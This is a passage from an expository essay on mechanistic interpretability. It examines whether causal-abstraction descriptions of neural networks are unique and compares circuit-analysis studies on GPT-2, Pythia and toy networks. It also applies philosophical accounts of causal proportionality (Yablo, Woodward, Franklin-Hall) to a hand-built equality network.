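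The other failure occurred with new names. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test swaps shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues gave the two sets entirely different names, even complex maps did not fit the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The results therefore show a failure to transfer only for the untrained model, although the paper's discussion describes it as general. The untrained model's earlier perfect score evidently depended on the map having been trained on the same names, much as the proof depends on a separate entry for each input.

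A failed search is weak evidence that no map exists. In one run on an untrained model, the map did not improve between roughly 4,000 and 6,000 training steps, then improved suddenly. For one of five further trained versions of the largest model, the search found no good map even though the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor training of the map.

### Whether such a mapping gives real control

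Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but still defend their definition of implementation. They argue, as they do for M*, that even a contrived translation is a complete guide to controlling the network. They suggest reading the proof as instructions for building the necessary operations. They also compare the theorem with older results showing that any agent that performs well enough must contain some structure that mirrors its surroundings. Those results also place no limit on the mapping, yet researchers usually welcome them.

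The translation in the proof does give control over the network's answers, but the algorithm adds nothing to that control. Building the translation requires already knowing which activations lead to which answers, and anyone who knows that can force any answer directly, without mentioning B1 or B2. Every other algorithm for the task gives the same control through its own translation, so the control is no reason to prefer one algorithm over another. Geiger, Harding and Icard can accept this, since they hold that a claim of implementation may be true and still explain very little.

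The difficulty of learning the maps offers much less protection against triviality than they suggest. They say that Sutter and colleagues found the search "strikingly difficult" and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn the maps. This is true for the first object's identity and for untrained models tested on new names, but in most of the reported experiments reversible networks did learn the maps and scored close to 1 on swaps not used in training.

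### When the model decides what counts as an intervention

A related argument does not depend on neural networks. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, imagine a conversation about two measured quantities, A and B. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes as well. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. Because she counts an action as "setting B" only when A behaves as she predicted, her prediction cannot fail, even if B causes A.

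Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this way of matching actions to interventions, every causal model that fits the data gathered without interfering also passes every experiment. They then show how hard the circle is to avoid. Four requirements each look reasonable:

- If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
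- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies which the model's arrows rule out does not count as an intervention.

Any rule that satisfies all four is the same as Sofia's, at least for actions that affect the measured quantities. To make a model testable, we have to give something up. We could count only actions that cut a variable off completely from its usual causes, or only the simplest action that achieves a given setting.

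In their example, "bad" cholesterol raises a heart disease score by two points per unit, and "good" cholesterol lowers it by one. A model that contains only total cholesterol can fit data collected without any intervention, with the score rising by half a point per unit of the total. If someone then raises bad cholesterol by one unit, the total rises by one and the score rises by two, but the model predicts a rise of only half a point. This refutes the model if the action counts as setting total cholesterol. Under Sofia's rule, however, the model's defender can reply that the action must also have interfered with heart disease directly.

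Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an exception because there seems to be no doubt about what intervening on a unit's activation means. That is true of H1 but not of B1, because the translation determines which operation on the network counts as setting B1. Alignment search trains the translation until the results match the high-level model's predictions, which is close to Sofia's procedure. The search avoids circularity only to the extent that the researcher limits the possible maps beforehand and tests the chosen map on swaps not used to choose it. If the maps are unrestricted and the network meets the five premises, the high-level model cannot fail.

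Sutter and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, and there is evidence that such variables exist. But once they allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity in the map a higher IIA justifies.

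## How many descriptions can pass a strict test

Many descriptions can pass a strict test even when only simple mappings are allowed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation and test each one. Many passed perfectly, and none of these depended on the elaborate re-codings of Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

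### Counting the explanations of a small network

The simplest task was XOR, whose answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways, both common in interpretability research. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is switched off, and then work out what its units compute. The second is to write an algorithm as a high-level model and then look for places in the network that behave like its variables.

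In one small XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as an arrangement of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings into the same network.

As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these counts, presumably because the same units had to perform more computations. In a larger network that distinguished between two handwritten digits, the last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

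### Four kinds of non-uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways an explanation can fail to be unique. All four can occur in the hand-built equality network with small changes.

Several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. If we set K3, K4 or both to zero, the equality network still answers all sixteen inputs correctly. Zeroing any other hidden unit causes an error. So four of the 256 subsets of the hidden units are enough to answer every input correctly.

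One circuit can also have several interpretations. The smallest of those four has six hidden units, each of which is either 0 or 1 on actual inputs. We can interpret H1 as representing "the first object is larger than the second", which is true when H1 is 1, or "the first object is not larger", which is true when H1 is 0. The same choice exists for every unit, so this circuit has 64 descriptions that differ only in which value counts as "true". The circuit is also ambiguous in a way that relabelling does not explain. H1 and H2 are never both 1 on any input, so we cannot determine from ordinary runs whether the network treats the left pair as different when at least one of these units is 1 or only when exactly one is.

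Several algorithms can fit the same network. Suppose we add a layer at the start, L1 to L4, that copies the four inputs unchanged. A crossed algorithm checks whether the first object equals the third (E1) and whether the second equals the fourth (E2), then answers 1 if E1 equals E2. With only two kinds of object, this always gives the right answer, because both it and the original algorithm in effect check whether the number of 1s is even. We can map E1 to L1 and L3, and E2 to L2 and L4. Take the base 0, 0, 1, 0, where E1 is 0 and E2 is 1, and the source 1, 0, 1, 0, where E1 is 1. Swapping in the source's values for L1 and L3 gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and the network answers 1, as the crossed algorithm predicts. All 256 such swaps succeed. All 256 also succeed for the original algorithm, with B1 mapped to L1 and L2. Each mapping only groups units and merges their values.

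Finally, one algorithm can fit in several places. Let D be 1 if the two pairs agree, meaning both match or both differ. Suppose the high-level model computes D and copies it to the output. We can read D from the whole first layer of the original network or from the whole second layer. Either choice passes every swap, because all the information about the input goes through both layers.

### Notation and size

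Many of these explanations may be the same explanation written differently. A circuit with nine two-valued units has 512 relabellings, so an average of 535.8 readings per circuit need not amount to hundreds of algorithms. Circuits may also differ only by spare parts, as K3 and K4 do on ordinary inputs. Counting such variants separately overstates how much the explanations disagree. But the crossed algorithm is not a relabelling, because it compares different objects and its intermediate values cannot be worked out from B1 and B2.

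Two largely different circuits can suffice for the same task in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of GPT-2 for sets of connections that suffice for indirect object identification, the task with Juana and Kristi. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for using the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. For circuits, this result answers the other common objection, that networks with a handful of units tell us little about language models.

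Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit found by twenty such searches. With everything else switched off, those 11 still gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues removed those three from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to about 52%. New searches that could not use the three found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the whole task, although good circuits without them existed for each of the two sentence patterns separately. These results make it hard to accept the researchers' view that the small overlap is evidence against a common core.

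The number of circuits also depends on what they have to reproduce. In these searches, a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this requirement with a stricter one, under which a circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. The smallest overlap between any two circuits rose from about 6% to 34% under the stricter requirement.

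Circuits that look different may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model should produce D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. They drew the tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the circuits had different connections. But a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, depending on a cue, and the same tests detected a difference. The tests would therefore probably have detected different mechanisms in the copying task if there were any, at least down to the level of connections between components.

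In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined an even more specific kind of claim, that a particular group of neurons produces an answer. In one example, a two-step question leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the first-step question makes the model answer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in a set of similar questions, using three language models. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the full group changed the preferred answer, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

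These subsets do not look like separate mechanisms either. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so any subset with a large enough total effect suffices. Separate subsets sufficed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the data. The work on language models thus answers the objection about size for circuits, but it gives much less reason to think that one language model fits many different algorithms under simple mappings.

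### Nested and rival descriptions

Two descriptions are nested if one is a coarser version of the other. They are rivals if they differ in their intermediate steps or in where those steps occur in the network, and neither is a coarser version of the other. A count of passing descriptions includes both kinds, but only rivals give us reason to doubt that we have found the right algorithm.

Three descriptions of the equality network form a nested chain. The most detailed is the one with B1 and B2. A coarser one uses a single variable S, the number of unequal pairs, and outputs 1 if S is 0 or 2. The coarsest uses D, which records only whether the pairs agree. In the original network, S is the sum of H1 to H4, and D is 1 when that sum is 0 or 2.

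Nine patterns of activation occur in the first layer on actual inputs. They fall into four groups:

| Number of patterns | B1, B2 | S | D | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three descriptions give the right answer in every row, whether the pattern came from the current input or from an intervention. Each is therefore an exact constructive abstraction of the network for interventions that set the first-layer units to values they actually take.

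The descriptions differ in which interventions they cover. The one with B1 and B2 lets us change the left pair's result while the right pair's result follows from the input. It doesn't cover any changes to the second layer, or changes to H1 alone, which concern whether one object is larger than the other.

The description with S covers only interventions that set all four first-layer units together. "Set B1 to 0" has no counterpart in it, because S would be 1 if the right pair matches and 2 if it doesn't. It also doesn't distinguish an unequal left pair from an unequal right pair, since both give S = 1. The description with D loses more detail, because it treats "set S to 0" and "set S to 2" as the same intervention, "set D to 1".

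The test is also easier for the coarser descriptions to pass. Swapping S or D replaces the entire first layer, so the network gives the source's answer. Any accurate network would do the same if all its information about the input passed through that layer, whatever it computed there. A perfect IIA for S or D therefore adds almost nothing to the fact that the network solves the task. With B1 and B2, a swap can produce an answer that neither input gives on its own, so success is much more informative.

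Once we know that the description with B1 and B2 fits, we don't need to test the other two. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that an abstraction of an abstraction of a network is itself an abstraction of that network. All three descriptions can be true together, and the choice among them depends on how much detail an explanation needs.

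The crossed algorithm is a rival to the one with B1 and B2, because neither algorithm's steps can be computed from the other's. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same values of B1 and B2 but different values of E1. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 have the same values of E1 and E2 but different values of B1. D is a coarser version of both algorithms, since E1 equals E2 exactly when B1 equals B2, so evidence for D alone can't favour either one.

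The crossed algorithm fails in the original network, which has no copying layer, because the first layer does not distinguish 0, 0, 0, 0 from 1, 1, 0, 0. The model that stores the first object's identity fails for the same reason. With the copying layer added, the crossed algorithm passes only because its variables are in a layer where no comparison has yet taken place. Only the original algorithm can be followed one layer further, into H1 to H4. This is a good reason to prefer the original, but a researcher who tested only the copying layer would not discover it.

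Descriptions that differ only in location may be compatible. For instance, D in the first layer and D in the second are successive steps in a longer high-level model that contains both.

### When two networks share an interpretation

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between networks. Sun and Toneva count two high-level models as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition depends on a fixed level of detail. They prove that without one, any two networks that give the same outputs share an interpretation, since both can be described as computing the answer from the input in a single step. The same thing happens at the coarse end of the chain, where the two rival algorithms become identical.

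They also prove that for any two networks with the same outputs, there is a third that runs both side by side and averages their results. Each network's algorithm correctly describes its own half of the third network, but neither passes an interchange test on the combined output, because a swap that reverses the answer in one half moves the average only halfway.

Sun and Toneva developed a procedure called Congruity to compare networks whose algorithms nobody knows. They first make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, assuming that this leaves the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how accurately a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. If the networks share an interpretation, the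 two results should be about equally common, and the score is near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

They tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and trained 100 networks of varying architecture to implement each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group as a whole, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score seems to reflect degrees of similarity between algorithms, which a yes-or-no test would not show.

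Earlier researchers had found different circuits for indirect object identification in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. On this task, average scores were 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with the earlier work, but models in one family also share much of their design and training data, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. The test with known algorithms doesn't rule this out, because Sun and Toneva trained those networks to reproduce the internal steps of a given program. A high score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm. At best, it lets researchers interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

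### What would make a description unique

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) borrows a definition of uniqueness from statistics. A researcher specifies which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only allowed one with the smallest expected error, apart from differences the researcher has chosen in advance to ignore. Relabelling 0 and 1 would be a sensible difference to ignore. IIA fits this scheme, with interchange interventions as the questions.

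Researchers can reduce the number of candidates by allowing fewer explanations, for example by preferring the smallest, or by testing the network in more ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more tests when a network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. Preferring small circuits does not help to choose between two pathways of the same size that play interchangeable roles.

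In the equality network, preferring the smallest circuit selects the six-unit circuit without K3 and K4, which misdescribes the network. In the base input 0, 1, 1, 0, both pairs differ. Replacing only H1 with its value from the source input 1, 0, 0, 0 leaves H1, H2 and H3 all equal to 1. The full network then gives Y = 0 and answers 1, while the six-unit circuit gives Y = 1 and answers 0. The two circuits disagree on this swap even though they agree on every input and on every swap of B1 or B2. The swap also resolves the earlier ambiguity, because the full network still treats the left pair as different when H1 and H2 are both 1.

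More demanding tests do not always leave one candidate. In the blog post *how far can observation take us*, which studies a toy network, comparing inputs and outputs failed to separate the competing circuits even far outside the training data. In a later post from the same series, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several circuits also tied when the activations inside the circuit were replaced. Replacing the activations outside it singled out one set of units, but circuits with those units and different connections still scored the same.

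Some features of a network make ties more likely. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports experiments on small networks trained on logical tasks. Wider hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits, in line with the results of Méloux and colleagues. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly related to uniqueness. Simpler tasks left a network with one causal pathway but more redundant circuits, which may explain why training on several tasks reduced the number of equivalent circuits. Language models have very wide layers, which should increase that number, but they also learn many tasks at once, which should reduce it. The experiments on small networks do not show which effect is larger.

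## Proportionality: enough detail and no more

The three nested descriptions of the equality network, with (B1, B2), S and D as their variables, are all true, so we can't choose among them by testing fit further. They differ in how detailed they are. Under proportionality, a criterion from the philosophy of causation, a description of a cause should have enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

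### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets and no others. Someone shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. We could say it pecked because the target was red, or because the target was scarlet. "Red" seems the better answer, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo makes this precise with a relation he calls screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Red screens off scarlet, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. A cause is enough for its effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself. The effect requires the cause if no more general version screens off the cause. Red meets both conditions. Scarlet fails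 the second because red screens it off, and "coloured" fails the first because the pigeon would have ignored a blue target.

Yablo wanted to defend mental causation against the objection that if a brain state is sufficient for a wince, the pain seems to play no part in causing it. But if the person would still have winced had the same pain occurred with different neural activity, the pain screens off the particular brain state and is the more proportional cause.

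It is less clear what is wrong with a disproportionate cause. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* distinguishes three answers: the causal claim is false, it explains less well, or it is true but misleading to assert. In 1992 Yablo wrote that causes need not be proportional, though we should normally prefer the more proportional candidate, but the later paper states proportionality as a condition on every cause. The second answer fits the equality network best. All three descriptions of the network correctly predict the interventions they cover, so any reason to prefer one must be that it explains better.

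### Woodward's versions

Woodward (2018) takes this second view in *Explanatory autonomy*. His minimal condition for X to cause Y is that some intervention on X, in the given background, would change Y. Scarlet meets this condition, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking. The claim that scarlet causes the pecking is therefore true, but it leaves out that the pigeon also pecks at other reds.

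Woodward's earlier definition, from 2010, required the description of the cause to give accurate information about when each state of the effect occurs, and to give only that information, so that different states of the cause go with different states of the effect. The second requirement was too strong. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagined a quantity X that determines Y by a rule under which X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. Explaining Y by this rule is fine, but the 2010 definition counts the explanation as defective. Woodward also accepts a counterexample about the choice of variables from *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall 2016).

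His 2018 version compares causal claims about the same effect that all meet the minimal condition. Other things being equal, we should prefer the claim that most fully represents what the effect depends on. A claim can fall short by falsity, if it includes a dependence that doesn't exist, or by omission, if it leaves out one that does. Claims can omit more or less, so proportionality is a matter of degree.

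This version permits coarse descriptions without requiring them. Suppose we record the exact shade of every target and add a rule that lists which shades lead to pecking. The variable makes needless distinctions, but together with the rule it represents the dependence as fully as "red" does. Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* gives a similar case. A hook holds up to 20 pounds, and a picture that weighs 32 pounds falls. We can cite the weight of 32 pounds and add that pictures above 20 pounds fall. This explanation is complete, even though 32 pounds is more specific than the fall requires.

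High-level causal models of networks always have Hitchcock's format, because each variable comes with a rule. The model with B1 and B2 distinguishes two matching pairs from two differing ones, which is unnecessary for the answer, but its rule for C ignores that distinction. So the three nested descriptions tie under Woodward's 2018 version if the only effect is the network's answer. To rank D above the others, we need a version that also penalises surplus detail.

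Woodward distinguishes proportionality from stability, which concerns whether a causal relation still holds when background conditions change. The hand-built equality network works for objects coded by any whole numbers from 0 to 199, but it wrongly answers 0 for the input 200, 0, 1, 0, in which both pairs differ. This failure limits the stability of the relation between B1, B2 and the answer, but it doesn't make the variables too fine or too coarse for objects coded 0 and 1.

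Specificity differs from proportionality in that it concerns how finely one can control the effect through the cause. *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) uses the standard example of DNA. Different changes to a DNA sequence lead to distinct changes in an organism's development, whereas interfering with the machinery that reads the DNA has broad effects. Red is proportional to pecking, but it offers control over only two outcomes, pecking and not pecking.

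### Grouping states by their effects

Machine-learning researchers arrived at a similar idea from a practical problem. An image consists of a great many pixels, and we may want to know which feature of it causes some behaviour without having a list of candidate features. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, answer by grouping images according to what they do. If T is the behaviour, two images i and j belong to the same group exactly when

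P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)),

where man(I = i) means replacing the image with i and leaving everything else alone. The cause of the behaviour is the variable whose value is the image's group.

In their example, a hidden coin toss puts a vertical bar in the image and separately makes the behaviour more likely. A second toss puts in a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars therefore predict the behaviour, but only the horizontal bar affects it when painted into an image. The method therefore groups images only by whether they contain a horizontal bar.

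Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extend the method to cases where nobody has chosen a high-level effect either. They simulated 100 neurons, some of which respond to images. A horizontal bar usually makes some of the neurons fire together in a pulse, and a vertical bar usually makes the same neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm. The other neurons are sometimes rhythmic too, but the image doesn't influence them. The method groups images that have the same effect on the recordings, and it groups two recordings together if they are as likely as each other whichever image is shown. From 10,000 simulated images, it recovered the four combinations of bars and the four combinations of pulse and rhythm. Sorting the recordings by appearance would have split each combination of pulse and rhythm in two, according to whether the other neurons were rhythmic.

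Chalupka and colleagues call the result the fundamental causal partition, the coarsest grouping that keeps all the causal information. But it is fundamental only relative to what the researchers recorded. If they had recorded only whether a pulse occurred, images with and without a vertical bar would have fallen into the same group. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) makes this dependence explicit by defining the coarsened cause with respect to a named effect.

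### When a variable is too coarse

Merging states that have different effects makes interventions ambiguous, as Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines illustrated in 2004 with total cholesterol. In Jørgensen and colleagues' version, bad cholesterol adds two points per unit to a heart disease score and good cholesterol removes one. If a person has 100 units of bad cholesterol and 50 of good, we can set the total to 160 by adding ten units of either kind. Adding the bad kind raises the score by 20 points, while adding the good kind lowers it by 10. Setting total cholesterol to 160 therefore has no definite effect on the score.

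A variable has determinate intervention effects if setting it to a value has the same result whichever low-level state we use to do so. Red meets this condition for pecking, but total cholesterol fails it for heart disease. We can define a proportional cause as the coarsest variable whose effects are determinate. In a system where every low-level state has a definite effect, this is the grouping that causal feature learning finds. The definition also keeps both halves of Yablo's idea, because determinacy makes the cause enough for the effect, and choosing the coarsest such variable removes detail the effect doesn't require.

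One argument for making a description as coarse as determinacy allows is that the coarser claim is more informative. If changing a target from red to another colour stops the pecking, then changing it from scarlet to cyan does too, but the reverse doesn't follow. This argument applies only to claims about a single effect. If D fixes the network's answer, then B1 and B2 together also fix it, but we can't infer from this what happens when only B1 changes.

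In the cholesterol example, the coarsest variable with determinate effects is twice the bad cholesterol minus the good, which is cholesterol's contribution to the score. Whenever low-level states fix the effect exactly, the coarsest such variable groups together all the states that lead to the same result, so the groups correspond one to one with the results. This is still informative for the pigeon, because we know what red is independently of the pecking and can discover that the colours that lead to pecking are the reds. For a network, we may have no such independent description of the groups.

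### A measure, applied to the network

Gebharter and Eronen turn proportionality into a number. They use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: two equally likely values make one bit and four make two. The mutual information I(Y; X̂) is the amount by which learning the value of X after an intervention reduces the uncertainty about Y. The hat means that X varies by intervention, which excludes correlations due to a common cause. Their score is

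PROP(Y; X̂) = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y, X̂),

where H(Y, X̂) is the uncertainty about both variables together. The score is 1 if each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect and vice versa. Any uncertainty about the effect that remains once we know the cause lowers it, and so does any uncertainty about the cause that remains once we know the effect. These correspond to the two parts of Woodward's 2010 definition.

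In one of their examples, a low-level cause has four equally likely states, and a high-level cause merges them into two. For an effect with two values, the high-level cause scores 1 and the low-level cause scores 0.5. For an effect with four values, the scores are reversed. They conclude that one can't decide in advance which level is more proportional.

The equality network behaves the same way. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the first layer has three bits of entropy, (B1, B2) has two, S has one and a half, and D has one. If the effect is the answer alone, each score is one divided by the description's entropy, because each description fixes the answer and the answer has one bit of entropy.

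Now we also ask what the answer would be if we made the left pair match and kept the right pair as it is. To find out, we set H1 and H2 to zero and leave H3 and H4 alone. The answer is then 1 if the right pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. The effect is now a pair of answers, one from the ordinary run and one from the altered run.

| Description of the first layer | PROP for the ordinary answer | PROP for both answers |
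|---|---|---|
| All four units | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B1, B2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| S | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 0.50 |

D is the best choice if we only want to explain the ordinary answer, but it merely restates the output. It specifies whether the two pairs agree, which is the question the network has to answer, and not how the network answers it.

(B1, B2) is the coarsest description detailed enough to determine both answers. Neither S nor D always determines whether the right pair matches, so neither can settle the second question. On Woodward's 2018 version, S and D also now omit something, but (B1, B2) is no better than the full list of units, which is just as complete.

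The scores should be read with some caution, because the measure lets economy make up for missing information. For both answers, S scores higher than the list of all four units, although S, unlike the list, doesn't settle both questions. The scores also depend on how often each input occurs. If there were ten equally common kinds of object, each pair would match only a tenth of the time, and the score of (B1, B2) for the ordinary answer would rise from 0.50 to about 0.73, even though the network and its rules would be the same. On Gebharter and Eronen's measure of causal specificity, which divides the mutual information by the entropy of the effect alone, all four descriptions score 1 for the ordinary answer because each gives full control over it.

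We can also reach (B1, B2) by taking the second layer as the effect. K3 and K4 record separately whether each pair matches, so first-layer patterns have the same effect on the second layer exactly when they have the same values of B1 and B2. This depends on K3 and K4, which the network doesn't need for its ordinary answers. If we took only K1 and K2 as the effect, the two cases where B1 equals B2 would merge, leaving three groups.

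### Which effects to include

When a model has to cover more effects, a finer description tends to be better. Hitchcock points out that a picture's weight also determines the cost of shipping it and whether he can lift it, so a model of all these effects does better with one variable for the weight in pounds than with a separate variable for each effect. In a reply, Woodward agrees and suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables instead of single pairs of cause and effect. A description of a network usually has to account for many interventions at once, which is a reason to apply proportionality to its variables as a group.

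Someone still has to choose which effects to explain. Woodward accepts that this choice partly reflects the investigator's interests and thinks no theory of explanation can avoid this. Once we have chosen the effects, the network's causal structure determines which descriptions are detailed enough.

The choice of contrasts can also determine which of two rival algorithms proportionality favors. In the version of the network with a copying layer, the original algorithm and the crossed one both fit. If we want to explain the ordinary answer and the answer after setting the copies of the first and second objects to 0, the coarsest sufficient description of the copying layer is (B1, B2). If we instead set the copies of the first and third objects to 0, the new answer depends on whether the second object equals the fourth, and the coarsest sufficient description is (E1, E2), the variables of the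 crossed algorithm. Each description scores 1 for its own pair of answers. Proportionality ranks descriptions only relative to a stated effect and set of contrasts, and here it gives no reason to change the copy of the first object together with that of the second rather than that of the third.

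## Whether proportionality can choose the variables

Proportionality ranks the variables that someone proposes. In the pigeon example these were red and scarlet, and in the equality network they were B1, B2, S and D, all sensible candidates. Franklin-Hall asks what happens if we allow every variable we could define. She argues that proportionality then either doesn't favor high-level descriptions or favors descriptions that no scientist would accept.

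### Franklin-Hall's dilemma

Her target is Woodward's interventionist account of explanation. On this account, a minimal explanation of an event gives the value that some variable had and describes how an intervention on that variable would have changed the event. Many explanations of the same event meet this minimal standard, and proportionality is meant to find the best of them. Her argument that it can't starts from three premises:

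- A variable can be anything that has at least two possible values.
- A cause is proportional to its effect if each value of the cause goes with its own value of the effect, as Woodward required in 2010.
- If an event depends on anything at all, then some exact state of the world led to it, and some other exact state would have led to a different outcome.

We can therefore always make a very detailed variable perfectly proportional by giving it just those two exact states as its values. For the pigeon, the values could be scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so the match is one to one, as it is for red and non-red. Similarly, we can explain a car crash by a speed of 50 miles per hour, as opposed to 20, or by a speed above 30, as opposed to 30 or less. Proportionality gives no reason to prefer the coarser variable in either case. Franklin-Hall thinks people overlook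 this because they contrast scarlet with "not scarlet". That variable fails because it implies that the pigeon would ignore crimson.

The obvious repair is to require that the values of the cause cover every circumstance that could produce or prevent the effect, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity. By this standard, red and non-red are better values than scarlet and cyan, which leave out crimson and green. But a pigeon may also peck if someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum. A variable with the values "shown red, or fed, or tickled, or stimulated" and "none of these" covers more circumstances than red and non-red and still matches pecking one to one, so it is better still by this standard. The problem is general, since most events could have come about in several ways. When rabbits become scarce after foxes multiply, an ecologist cites the foxes. To satisfy exhaustivity,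 the ecologist would have to cite "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake", which no longer identifies what made the rabbits scarce.

Franklin-Hall argues that balancing proportionality against stability would still not rule out empty explanations. A red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from the eye are intact, whereas food may need moving air to carry its smell. The long disjunction depends on all these conditions, so it is less stable than red alone. But we can write the conditions into the variable: "shown red in good light with intact nerves, or fed in moving air", and so on. The new variable matches the effect one to one, covers every case and needs no further background conditions, so there is no longer a trade-off between proportionality and stability. Yet it amounts to "the pigeon is in circumstances that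 make it peck", the kind of explanation Molière mocked when he had a doctor attribute opium's effect to its power to induce sleep.

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a limit on the variables themselves, but she is wary of the two limits she considers. The first admits only metaphysically natural properties, but we would probably learn which properties are natural by looking at the ones scientists already use. The second, from John Campbell, prefers variables that we can manipulate in practice. The best explanation would then change with our tools, and it is hard to see how this limit would apply to astrophysics.

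### Scarlet and cyan

The half of the dilemma about the narrow variable is easier to answer. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, starts from the interventionist view that explanation aims to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Changing a target from scarlet to cyan is one way of changing it from red to non-red. Anyone who has the explanation in terms of red therefore already knows what the narrow explanation offers, and also knows that green would have prevented the pecking and crimson would not.

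Other versions of proportionality lead to the same conclusion. Under Woodward's 2018 version, the narrow variable is less proportional because it omits relevant information. If we define a proportional cause as the coarsest variable with determinate effects, the narrow variable does not qualify because red and non-red are coarser and also have determinate effects.

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, agrees, with the qualification that a variable's values must exclude one another and exhaust the possibilities under consideration. Scarlet and cyan do not exhaust the possibilities if a paint chip could be any colour, but they do if the chips come from a factory that makes only those two colours, and then there is nothing wrong with the narrow variable. On this view, two variables compete only when both exhaust the same range of possibilities. This answers the first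 half of the dilemma well, but it requires someone to state the range before proportionality can rank anything.

### Red, or fed, or tickled

The disjunction needs a different reply. Blanchard points out that the disjunction lacks some of the information in the simpler explanation. If the pigeon pecked because the target was red, then changing only the colour would have prevented the pecking. We learn from the disjunction only that the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had made sure it was neither shown red nor fed nor tickled. Blanchard therefore gives a variable credit for covering more circumstances only when those circumstances exclude one another. A variable earns credit for covering both scarlet and crimson, since a target can't be both all over, but not for covering both red and tickling, since a pigeon can see red while someone tickles it.

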